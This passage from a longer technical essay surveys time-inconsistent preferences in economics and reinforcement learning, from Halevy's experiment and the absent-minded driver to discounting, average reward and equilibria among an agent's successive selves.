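To measure all three properties, Halevy ran an experiment with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 and an amount between $99 and $110 paid a week later, and he used their choices to find the smallest later amount for which each would wait. In week 0 he asked about payments in weeks 0 and 1, and about payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4 he asked again about weeks 4 and 5. A student was stationary if the two answers given in week 0 matched,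 time-consistent if the two answers about weeks 4 and 5 matched, and time-invariant if the two answers about an immediate payment, given in weeks 0 and 4, matched.

The students met every week for class anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. A coin toss decided whether the week 0 or the week 4 choice about the later pair would count. This gave students a reason to answer both honestly, but it might also have tempted them to give the same answer twice as a hedge. In a second version of the experiment, with a gap of five weeks, Halevy therefore didn't tell students beforehand what the second round would involve, and paid them for it according to their later choices only. (Most students in both versions were actually paid for similar choices involving about $10, and a few in each class for the $100 ones.)

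| Properties of the $100 choices | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time-consistent only | 15 | 3 |
| Stationary only | 25 | 12 |
| Time-invariant only | 12 | 6 |
| None | 24 | 16 |
| Total students | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 48% of the students were time-consistent, or almost 60% if differences of a dollar don't count. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had stationary preferences, so a survey in week 0 would have missed them. Fifteen students whose answers in week 0 were not stationary were consistent.

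The usual explanation of inconsistency is present bias, an extra weight on immediate rewards that stays the same from week to week. It predicts that a student will be time-invariant but not stationary, and will demand more for waiting when the earlier payment is immediate. Only 3 of the 117 students fit this pattern, and only 5 of the 59 in the second version. This is strong evidence against treating all changes of plan as present bias, at least for choices about money.

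It is weaker evidence about how many people are inconsistent in Strotz's sense, because his definition assumes that nothing unexpected happens. Some students may have been unexpectedly short of cash in week 4. Halevy considers this explanation and finds some support for it. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one round, and only 4 of them were time-invariant. But even without these 25, 15 of the 53 students with stationary choices were inconsistent. Distrust may explain why some students were consistent but not stationary. A student who doubts that the experimenter will come back may insist on money today, yet be willing to wait from week 4 to week 5 if the experimenter does return.

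A person can also violate time invariance without any change in tastes. *Time consistency and stationarity*, a blog post replying to Halevy, gives an example. Suppose you like wine now and then but not two days in a row. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you know you will have some in nine days. You want wine today and don't want it in ten days, so your preferences aren't stationary. When the tenth day comes you still don't want wine, so you are consistent. But you violate time invariance, because you want wine "today" when asked now but not when asked in ten days.

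Halevy's definitions compare one dated payment with another and leave out what else happens. The post argues that this implicitly assumes that a payment's value doesn't depend on what comes before or after it, although Halevy writes that he makes no such assumption. If preferences instead range over whole histories, including the past, time invariance and consistency no longer imply stationarity. The independence assumption may be harmless for small sums of money a few weeks apart, but it would be a poor one for meals or medical treatment.

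### A penalty on variance

Conflict can also arise without discounting. Investors often want a high expected payoff and a low variance, the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. In *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) use a coin toss to show that wanting both makes plans inconsistent even when there is only one payoff date and so nothing to discount.

After a coin toss, an agent will choose between two gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. If the coin lands heads, the options are H1, which pays $0 or $200, and H2, which pays $50 or $150. If it lands tails, they are T1, which pays $0 or $200, and T2, which pays $1,050 or $1,150. The agent wants to minimise the variance of the final payoff.

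Before the toss, the best plan is H2 after heads and T1 after tails. Both gambles have a mean of $100, and the variance of the whole plan is 6,250. Choosing T2 after tails would raise that variance to 252,500, because the agent would end up with about $100 or about $1,100, depending on the coin. But once the coin has landed tails, the agent prefers T2, which has a variance of 2,500, to T1, which has a variance of 10,000. The agent had already planned for tails, so nothing unexpected caused the change of mind.

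The reason is that the variance before the toss has two parts:

var(X) = E[var(X|Y)] + var(E[X|Y])

X is the payoff and Y is the result of the toss. The first term is the average of the variances the agent will face after the toss. The second measures how far apart the mean payoffs are after heads and after tails, and it drops out of the agent's objective once the coin lands. An expected payoff has no such extra term, because today's expectation is the average of tomorrow's expectations.

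The conflict remains if the agent also values a higher mean, so it isn't limited to an agent that gives up $1,000 just to reduce variance, which may seem too strange to matter. Suppose the agent maximises the mean minus c times the variance. After tails, T2 has a higher mean and a lower variance, so the agent will choose it for any positive c. But before the toss, it will plan to choose T1 whenever c is greater than about 0.002.

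Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, turn the investor's problem into a new one with deterministic transitions, where the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal at every point the plan reaches. They can then solve it step by step. The solution is consistent within the new problem, but an investor who looks only at the variance that remains after the toss will still want T2.

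The agent in the coin example applies the same rule, "minimise the variance", at both moments, but this isn't a time-independent objective. Variance is a property of a whole set of possible worldlines rather than of each one, and the toss removes half of the set. Theories in which people overweight small probabilities have a similar problem. He and Zhou describe a gambler who is offered ten even bets of $1 and plans to play the tenth if she wins the first nine, because she overweights the tiny chance of winning all ten. If she wins nine, her chance of winning the last bet is one half, and she may prefer to stop.

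## What discounting settles and what it leaves open

An agent that discounts geometrically ranks futures the same way at every moment, even though the sum it maximises restarts at each step. Wolpert and Tumer therefore call the apparent change of objective "illusory". Their proof compares whole worldlines, which makes the result's assumptions easier to see.

### One ranking for every moment

Let G be the discounted sum over a whole worldline from time 0, and let u_t′ be the sum restarted at a later time t′:

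G = r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …

u_t′ = r(t′) + γr(t′+1) + γ²r(t′+2) + …

Now take two worldlines, A and B, that are identical before t′. Their rewards before t′ cancel, which leaves

G(A) − G(B) = γ^t′ × [u_t′(A) − u_t′(B)]

Since γ^t′ is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the worldline with the higher sum restarted at t′ also has the higher original sum. With γ = 0.9, an advantage of 5 at step 10 shrinks to about 1.74 when measured from step 0, but it remains positive. The same holds for expected sums, as long as both start from the same history.

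The proof fails if the worldlines have different pasts. Suppose A gives 10 at step 0 and nothing afterwards, while B gives nothing at step 0 and 5 at step 1. A is better under G (10 against 4.5), but B is better under u_1 (5 against 0). This disagreement doesn't matter for an agent that knows its past, because nothing it does at step 1 can change that past, but it does matter when a single decision has to apply to several possible pasts.

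The agent must also use the same reward function at every moment, although that function may depend on the state or the date. Suppose engineers reward a router for low delay, then at noon replace that reward function with one that rewards low cost. In the morning the router may plan to send the afternoon's traffic over a fast, expensive link, and then in the afternoon use a cheap one instead.

The last premise is that γ is constant and strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, an agent prefers a reward of 3 at step 12 to a reward of 2 at step 10. If γ has fallen to 0.7 by step 10, the 3 is then worth only 1.47, and the agent takes the 2. If γ were negative, the original sum and the sum restarted at t′ would rank options in opposite orders whenever t′ is odd. With γ = 0, the original sum ignores everything after step 0, while the restarted sum still counts the reward at t′. With γ = 1, both sums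 may be infinite, and then we can't compare options by subtracting one total from another.

Consistency doesn't require a constant γ, as power discounting showed. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out seven axioms for rational planning. One requires that taking an action not change how the agent ranks the ways of continuing after it. Discounted sums with a fixed γ satisfy all seven axioms, but so do some preferences that no fixed γ can represent. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever and may jump down to a lower path but never climb back. It values staying on the low path at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, and it assigns values to routes that change paths. If we assume a fixed γ and infer the rewards from the values of the high path and the mixed routes, the low path comes out at −30 and the middle path at −20,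 which reverses their order. To represent such preferences, the discount factor has to depend on the state and the action. It may exceed 1 for some state-action pairs, provided the agent discounts in the long run.

### One solution to the regress

If all moments share one ranking of futures, there is no conflict between them, but we still don't know which future will follow an action. Discounting helps with this too. Recall that Q^max(s, a) is the highest value that action a can have in state s. For a single agent with no last step, it satisfies

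Q^max(s, a) = expected value of [reward for a + γ × max_b Q^max(s′, b)]

where s′ is the next state and b is the action taken there. This is the regress of optimality written as an equation.

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* describes the usual solution. If any table of guesses q replaces Q^max on the right-hand side, the equation gives a revised table. The Bellman operator is the rule that turns one table into the next, and Q^max is its fixed point, the table it leaves unchanged.

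There is only one fixed point because revising two different tables brings them closer together. If their entries differ by at most D, their best entries for any next state also differ by at most D. Averaging over next states cannot widen this gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the revised tables differ by at most γD. This makes the revision operator a contraction. If both tables were fixed points, revising them would leave the gap between them unchanged, but a contraction shrinks any gap greater than zero, so the tables must be identical.

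The contraction also gives a way to calculate the value. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9. If it first guesses that the future is worth 0, its next three estimates are 1, 1.9 and 2.71. If it first guesses 100, they are 91, 82.9 and 75.61. Both sequences approach the correct value, 10. After fifty rounds, the estimate that started from 0 is about 0.052 too low, which matches the earlier limit on what all rewards after the fiftieth can add.

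For a single agent with discounted, bounded rewards, we can test whether a policy is optimal by checking whether any self can gain by departing from it for one step and then returning to it. If none can, the policy is an equilibrium among the agent's selves, and its values satisfy the equation. Those values must then equal Q^max, so the policy is optimal.

Suppose the agent in the daily switch example gets 1 point whenever a day's setting matches the previous day's, with γ = 0.9. If yesterday's setting was right, following the rule "always left" is worth 9, because the agent misses today's point and gets one on every later day. Leaving the switch on right today and returning to the rule tomorrow is worth 9.1, because it delays the mismatch by a day. The rule therefore fails the test, while "keep yesterday's setting" passes. Without discounting, "always left" would pass, because both courses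 contain one mismatch. Even with discounting, left and right are tied on the first day at 9 each, since the contraction guarantees a single value for each action but allows two actions to share the highest value.

The argument assumes that a single agent does all the maximising, and it can fail when several agents pursue different rewards. Even with one agent, discounting may give a unique solution to the wrong problem. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. The five steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15. The agent can also push against the wall at 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, pushing against the wall has an infinite cost. At γ = 0.9 it costs only 10, while walking to the goal costs 11.43, so the optimal policy is to stay at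 the wall. Walking to the goal is optimal only if γ is above roughly 0.915.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent with a fixed objective and no discounting can still face a conflict if he cannot tell one moment from another. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

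If the driver can't use a random device, his best plan is to continue at every junction, which is worth 1. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems worth 2. But if he is going to exit at junctions, he can't have passed one already, so this must be the first, where he should continue. That returns him to his original plan, and the same reasoning starts again.

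Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each junction. In the bar, the plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3. Over many trips with this plan, he would reach two second junctions for every three first ones, so at a junction he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he could now choose a new p for the rest of the trip, its expected payoff would be

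0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, while keeping to p = 2/3 gives 1.6. He now wants to exit twice as often as he planned. The only plan he would not want to revise has p = 4/9, and judged from the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

His preferences over complete trips are the same in the bar and at both junctions, so he does not face the kind of conflict that Strotz described. The problem comes from the premise about a shared past. The best p is 2/3 if he knows that he is at the first junction, and 0 if he knows that he is at the second, because home is then one turn away. He has to use a single p for both pasts, so the best p depends on how much weight each past gets.

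Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but they deny that there is any inconsistency. At a junction, they argue, the driver controls only what he does there. He should hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed. If that behaviour is to continue with probability 2/3, his two options are worth

exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

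continue: 0.6 × (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Since they are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by the same three authors, describes the best plan remaining optimal at the moment of action as a general phenomenon.

Piccione and Rubinstein make the same calculation and prove a general version of the result, but they don't think it resolves the paradox. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances. If he instead assumes that he will make the same choice at both junctions, he again arrives at p = 4/9. They find both assumptions plausible and neither universally valid.

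Treating the other junction as fixed can also let a bad plan pass as well as a good one, which is the usual drawback of equilibrium. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses between L and R, forgets the choice, and then chooses between l and r. The best plan is R followed by r, but L followed by l also passes because changing either choice alone wouldn't improve the outcome. Discounting would not help here, because the test for policies in the previous section assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, and the later self doesn't know this.

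The probability of 0.6, which comes from counting junctions over many trips, is open to dispute. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox depends on it. He connects the paradox with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin decides whether experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice, and the sleeper can't remember an earlier waking. "Thirders" count wakings and assign probability one third to the outcome with one waking, while "halfers" keep it at one half. Schwarz claims that halfers face no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a halfer-type rule, which divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the junctions on it, and think the puzzle remains. By their formula, the driver would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first junction and would want to continue with probability 5/12.

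*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows for both causal and evidential reasoning among an agent's selves and studies how hard it is to compute the resulting equilibria. It applies the same framework to teams whose members can't communicate freely.

Nobody in the original exchange disputes that 2/3 is the best policy to adopt in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to it "obviously the normative rule of behavior." An engineer who programs the car in advance therefore has an answer. The dispute is about how a driver who deliberates at the junction can reach the same answer.

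### One set of parameters for many states

Learning systems often have to use one policy for situations that call for different actions. An agent with few states can store a separate action for each in a table. Most large problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses function approximation, computing its action from a limited number of adjustable parameters such as the weights of a neural network. Changing the parameters to improve the agent's behaviour in one state may make it worse in another.

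*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studies an extreme case, in which an agent must treat two states identically because they look the same. In one example, each state has a different right action, which gives a reward of R, while the wrong action gives −R. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the state would get a discounted total of 10. An agent that always takes the same action gets at most −8, because at best it succeeds once and then fails forever. Choosing at random with equal probability gives 0, so randomising helps this agent just as it helps the driver. The paper also shows that there may be no policy that gives the highest value for every observation at once.

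A router that can't distinguish large packets from small ones has the same difficulty. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for sending a large packet north or a small one south, and 0 otherwise. Each new packet is large with probability 0.55, whatever the router did before. At γ = 0.9, the two simplest policies compare as follows.

| | Always north | Always south |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the present packet is large | 5.95 | 4.05 |
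| Value if the present packet is small | 4.95 | 5.05 |
| Average reward per step | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A router that could detect packet sizes would get 10 in either state. This router cannot, so it gets less than 10 in at least one state. North is better if the present packet is large, south is better if it is small, and any random mixture of the two gives a value between them in both rows.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting has a fundamental defect in continuing tasks, which have no natural end. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists when a table stores a separate entry for each state. With function approximation, the parameters may be unable to represent that policy, and the policies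 they can represent may each be better than the others in some states and worse in others. None of them is then optimal under the definition. An optimisation problem needs a single number for each candidate policy, which the usual definition doesn't provide.

If we know how likely the agent is to start in each state, we can score every policy by averaging its discounted values, weighted by those probabilities. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the discounted objective this way, as the expected discounted sum over the histories that a policy produces. Maximising this score is a valid optimisation problem, so the title of the 2019 paper is too strong if it means that discounting can never yield one.

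Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and reject it. They say a start-state objective gives too much weight to the early part of an agent's life, and a long-lived agent may never see its start states again. In the router example, if the first packet is always small, south has the higher start-state score, 5.05 against 4.95. The router then gains 1 on its first packet and loses an average of 0.1 on every packet after that. This is a good reason to doubt that the objective describes what the engineers want, but it doesn't show that the objective is ill-defined.

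If we instead weight each state by the share of time the agent spends in it, discounting disappears from the objective. For "always north", the weighted value is 0.55 × 5.95 + 0.45 × 4.95 = 5.5, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.55, the average reward. The same thing happens for any γ below 1. An agent that starts from its long-run mix of states has the same expected reward at every step, so the weighting of the steps doesn't matter. But algorithms don't usually work with this average. Q-learning, for example, estimates discounted values and chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state, so its behaviour can still depend on γ.

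Another option is to raise γ. In the router example, north becomes better in both states once γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Naik and colleagues accept that above some critical value of γ, the discounted-optimal policy also maximises average reward. But that value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent doesn't know in advance, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

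Common learning methods don't maximise the start-state score either. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards. For the start-state score, the correct adjustment multiplies the contribution of step t by γ^t. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that researchers have often mistaken a version without this factor for the true gradient. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) prove that this version need not be the gradient of any function, and that in some tasks it drives the agent towards the worst possible policy.

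The missing factor is the same γ^t′ that appears in Wolpert and Tumer's proof. It couldn't change the ranking in that proof, but when states share parameters, it determines the weight of a gain at step 50 relative to a loss at step 0, so dropping it can change which policy the agent learns.

### Maximising the average instead

Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward, which assigns one number to each policy and needs no discount factor. Several later papers take up the idea. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes discounting as a "crutch" for researchers who actually care about long-term average performance, and notes that few algorithms for deep neural networks maximise the average directly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses average reward because its pricing agents rely on function approximation, under which discounted values would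 only partly order their policies.

Discounted algorithms are still used even when the goal is average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) trains agents with discounted methods and scores them by average reward, partly because researchers understand those methods better. It relies on the result that when γ is close enough to 1, every discounted-optimal policy is also average-optimal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cautions that raising γ works best when the best action is clearly better than the alternatives, and that over long horizons the differences may become too small for function approximation to detect.

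Average reward doesn't always remove the dependence on the starting point. For a policy to have a single average, its long-run mix of states must be the same wherever it starts. The pricing paper explicitly assumes this, but the assumption fails if an agent can do something irreversible. Suppose an agent following a policy earns 1 per step if it starts in one building and 0 if it starts in another, and can never move between them. The policy's average then depends on the starting building, and to compare it with other policies we again need to decide how much weight to give each starting point.

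Average reward also gives little guidance about any one action. A finite number of rewards has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps, so the ranking of worldlines is the same at every moment, but an agent can waste a thousand steps without lowering its score. In the example of the reward that grows while the agent waits, collecting at the third step, collecting at the tenth and never collecting all have an average of zero. Theorists therefore supplement the average with the bias, which adds up how far the rewards from a given state exceed or fall short of the average. Because the average in the waiting example is zero, the bias is the undiscounted sum of the rewards. Collecting one step later is then always better, but never collecting is worst of all, so no policy is optimal.

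## Working back from a last moment

The undiscounted agent whose reward grows while it waits has no optimal policy. If it had to collect by step 100, the optimal policy would be to wait until step 100 and collect then. A final date also ends the regress in defining optimality, because the last self has no later choices to predict. The self before it has one later choice to predict and can work it out, the self before that has two, and so on back to the present.

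When all selves share an objective, each step of this backward induction passes back a single number for each situation, the highest value reachable from there. This shortcut fails when objectives differ. In the grain example, generation 2 values eating at 6, but generation 1 values the same meal at 3. So each self has to predict what its successors will do and value those actions by its own standards, as follows.

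1. For every situation that could arise at the last date, find the action that the last self prefers.
2. Move back one date. For each situation and each available action, use the choices from step 1 to fill in the rest of the history. Value that history by the objective of the self at this date, and pick the best action.
3. Do the same for each earlier date, filling in the history with the choices already found.

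He and Zhou call the result an intra-personal equilibrium. Let J_t(x; a, s) be the value, to the self at date t in state x, of taking action a now if all later selves follow strategy s. Then s is an equilibrium if

s(t, x) maximises J_t(x; a, s) over a, for every t and x

This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players are one agent's selves.

Consider again the person with 11 units to consume over three years, logarithmic satisfaction, and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The year 3 self consumes whatever is left. The year 2 self puts weights of 1 and 1/2 on the last two years, so if it has S units it consumes 2S/3. If the year 1 self consumes c, it leaves S = 11 − c, and it values the result at

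log c + ½ log(2S/3) + ⅓ log(S/3) = log c + ⅚ log S + a constant

The best choice is c = 6. A person who wrongly expects to keep to the plan of 6, 3 and 2 also consumes 6 in the first year, so predicting the later choices correctly changes only the forecast for the later years, to 3.33 and 1.67. This is a peculiarity of logarithmic utility, and in most problems correct prediction does change what the first self does.

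Strotz called this approach consistent planning, but his formula for it was wrong. He concluded that the person should discount exponentially, at the rate at which the true discount function falls at the present moment. His derivation lets each self rearrange consumption within its own short interval but fixes the total consumed there, and therefore the amount left to its successors. This omits the decision about how much to leave, for which the self needs to predict what its successors will do. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, recounts that Pollak found the analysis defective in 1968, which led to a long debate about equilibrium among selves.

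### A report and a film

An agent whose objectives conflict may be naive, precommitted or sophisticated. A naive agent makes the best plan by its present objective and assumes it will follow that plan, then does the same at the next date. A precommitted agent plans in the same way but can bind itself to carry out the plan. A sophisticated agent cannot bind itself, so it predicts its later choices and responds to them by backward induction.

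O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, compare naive and sophisticated people in two examples set on four Saturdays. A cinema shows a mediocre film on the first, a good one on the second, a great one on the third and a Johnny Depp film on the fourth, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. In the first example, a person has to write a report on one of the Saturdays, missing that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever day she writes it, so only the value of the missed film matters. In the second example, she has a coupon for one film and can't afford another ticket.

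Both people use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward now by 1 and a reward t steps away by βδᵗ. Here β is 1/2 and δ is 1, so everything after today counts half as much. The table gives the costs in the first example, starting from the last Saturday.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, as the naive person expects it | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated person expects it |
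|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | Must write | Must write |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (write on 4) | 6.5 (write on 4) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (write on 3) | 6.5 (write on 4) |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (write on 2) | 2.5 (write on 2) |

The naive person waits on the first Saturday because 2.5 is less than 3, on the second because 4 is less than 5, and on the third because 6.5 is less than 8. She writes the report on the fourth Saturday and misses the Depp film. The sophisticated person knows that she would also wait on the third Saturday, so she writes the report on the second because 5 is less than 6.5. Knowing on the first Saturday that she will do this, she waits. The naive person also expects on the first Saturday to write on the second, but she doesn't.

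In the second example, the same numbers are rewards.

| Saturday | Value of going now | Value of waiting, as the naive person expects it | Value of waiting, as the sophisticated person expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | Must go | Must go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (go on 4) | 6.5 (go on 4) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (go on 4) | 4 (go on 3) |
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (go on 4) | 2.5 (go on 2) |

The naive person waits twice, expecting to see the Depp film, and then gives in on the third Saturday because 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated person knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so she would go on the second, because 5 is more than 4. She knows this too, so she goes on the first, because 3 is more than 2.5, and sees the mediocre film.

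A consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report when doing so means giving up the least, and sees the film that is worth most. A precommitted person picks the Saturday that is best by the weights they hold on the first Saturday. The four types of person behave as follows.

| | Writes the report on | Sees a film on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Saturday 1 | Saturday 4 |
| Precommitted | Saturday 2 | Saturday 4 |
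| Naive | Saturday 4 | Saturday 3 |
| Sophisticated | Saturday 2 | Saturday 1 |

### Why foresight helps in one case and hurts in the other

Foresight makes waiting less attractive, because the sophisticated person knows that she will not use the extra time as well as she would like. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in problems of this kind she never acts later than a naive person with the same preferences. Foresight therefore counteracts present bias when the cost is immediate, because the bias then leads people to wait too long, but adds to it when the reward is immediate and the bias leads them to act too soon.

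Even a small bias can then cause large losses. Suppose there are twenty dates, β is 0.9, and a reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% per date. On any date before the last, a sophisticated person knows that her next self would take the reward. Waiting one date is worth only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much to her as taking it now, so she takes it on date 1 and gets 1. A naive person keeps planning to wait until the end and takes it on date 19, when it is about 5.6. Suppose instead that acting has a cost, which starts at 1 and grows by 5% per date. The naive person then delays until date 20, at a cost of about 2.5, while the sophisticated person acts on date 2, at a cost of 1.05.

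Foresight can also make a person do an unpleasant task earlier than she would with no bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, she can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 later if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on either other day, and the sports she would miss are worth 3, 8 and 13. A consistent person writes on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. With β = 1/2, writing on Saturday is worth 9 − 8 = 1 to her that day and leaving it until Sunday is worth 2.5, so she would put it off. A sophisticated person foresees this on Friday, when writing immediately is worth 6 − 3 = 3 and waiting until Sunday is worth 2.5, so she writes on Friday.

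He and Zhou warn that there may be no meaningful way to rank the types, because there is no common standard for comparing them. O'Donoghue and Rabin propose scoring each outcome as an imaginary self would before the first date, with equal weight on all dates. The two film examples can be compared without that standard, if each self counts what is still to come. In the report example, all four selves prefer the sophisticated person's date for the report to the naive person's. In the coupon example, the first three selves prefer the naive person's outcome, and the fourth gets nothing either way. So an agent that correctly predicts its later optimal choices can end up with a result that nearly all its selves consider worse than the naive agent's.

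Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, show how a naive agent could become sophisticated by repeating a problem and observing its own behavior. In each round, every self assumes that later selves will do what they did in the previous round. After the naive person has written the report on the fourth Saturday, her first and second selves expect the same delay again, so both would now write immediately. In the next round, the first self expects the second to write and goes back to waiting, which is the sophisticated strategy. The last two selves choose correctly from the start, and each round corrects at least one earlier self, so with four dates the process takes at most two rounds. In the coupon example, this process moves the film from the third Saturday to the second and then to the first, so the person does worse as she learns.

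Which type describes people better is an empirical question. O'Donoghue and Rabin see elements of both. People pay to enter alcohol clinics, which only makes sense if they expect to misbehave, but they also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lack today. Tyson complains that economists made sophistication "standard practice" without much argument. Economists have cited people's large holdings of pensions and other hard-to-spend assets as evidence of sophistication, but he thinks it may be more realistic to see some retirement plans as schemes by which employers and governments steer people's saving.

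### Ties and missing best actions

Backward induction requires each self's choice to be predictable, but a self that is indifferent between two actions could take either. Suppose the great film is worth 6.5 instead of 8. On the third Saturday, the sophisticated person then expects to lose 6.5 whether she writes the report or waits, so she is indifferent. If she would write then, her second self would wait, because 3.25 is less than 5, and her first self would write at once, because 3 is less than 3.25. If she would wait on the third Saturday, her second self would write and her first self would wait. The third self's choice between two equally good actions therefore determines whether she writes the report on the first or the second Saturday.

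O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that people act when indifferent, which gives one answer for each type. Another common rule is that a self breaks ties in favour of the self just before it. Here the second self wants the third to write, while the first wants the third to wait. If the number of options is finite, each self still has a best action and this disagreement affects only which outcome occurs, but there may be no best action if the options are continuous.

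Peleg and Yaari discovered this in *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes are Changing* (1973). Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give a version with four dates and β = 1/2, in which satisfaction equals consumption. The first self picks a number g between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − g. The second self then consumes either 0.4 or 1. If it consumes 0.4, the last two selves consume 1 each. If it consumes 1, the third self chooses either to consume g and leave the fourth nothing, or to consume nothing and leave the fourth 1.

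The third self values waiting at 0.5, so it takes g if g is above 0.5 and waits if g is below. If g is exactly 0.5, it is indifferent, and the second self would like it to wait. The earlier selves' choices follow by working back from the third self's choice.

| | g above 0.5 | g of 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Third self, if it has a choice | Takes g | Waits |
| Value to second self of consuming 1 | 1 + g/2, below 1.4 | 1.5 |
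| Value to second self of consuming 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Second self's choice | Consumes 0.4 | Consumes 1 |
| Value to first self | 2.2 − g | 2 − g |

(At g = 0.8 the second self is indifferent too, but the first self does badly there either way.)

The first self gets 1.69 from g = 0.51 and 1.699 from g = 0.501, and it can always do better by moving g closer to 0.5. But at exactly 0.5, the second self chooses differently and the first self gets only 1.5. No g below 0.5 gives the first self more than 1.6. The first self therefore has no best action, even though the problem has a last date and no uncertainty.

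The trouble comes from the tie at g = 0.5. If the third self took 0.5 instead of waiting, consuming 1 would be worth only 1.25 to the second self, so it would consume 0.4. The first self could then choose g = 0.5 and get 1.7, more than from any other g.

Having people always take the earlier reward when tied would not solve the problem in every case. Suppose instead that the first self consumes g, now between 0.4 and 0.6, the second self consumes 1, and the third self has the same choice as before. The first self gets 1 + g if the third self waits and 0.5 + 1.5g if it doesn't. If the third self takes g when tied, the first self can get as close as it likes to 1.5 by choosing g just below 0.5, but it gets 1.25 at 0.5 and at most 1.4 above it. This time there is a best action only if the tied self waits. In both problems, the third self at g = 0.5 has the same options and the same history of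 consumption, 0.5 followed by 1, so a tie-breaking rule based only on options and history will fail in one of them.

Peleg and Yaari instead treat the selves as players and look for a Nash equilibrium, letting a self's choice also depend on which decisions earlier selves faced. Either action is a best response for a tied self, so an equilibrium can break the tie in whichever way makes the earlier selves' choices best responses too. In the first problem, the third self takes 0.5 when tied, and in the second it waits. In *Consistent Plans*, Goldman (1980) proved that a solution of this kind, a subgame-perfect equilibrium, exists whenever there are finitely many selves, their preferences are continuous, and their sets of options are closed and bounded.

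Gul and Pesendorfer object that the solution often makes behaviour jump when the problem changes only slightly, which removes much of the reason for using continuous choices. They also generalize the counterexample. Suppose preferences are continuous, more consumption is always better, and the selves can disagree even about very small stakes. Then if there are more than three dates, Strotz's procedure fails to give an answer for some decision problems. It may still work for many others, as it did for the person with 11 units.

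Bernheim and Ray's *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* (1986) studies plans in which past decisions matter only through the current state, such as the amount of capital left. These plans don't generally exist, but they do when the horizon is finite and production is uncertain. The intuition is that if chance affects what a later self inherits, a small change in an earlier self's action only slightly changes the probability that the later self will switch actions, so the earlier self no longer faces a sudden drop.

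### Binding later selves

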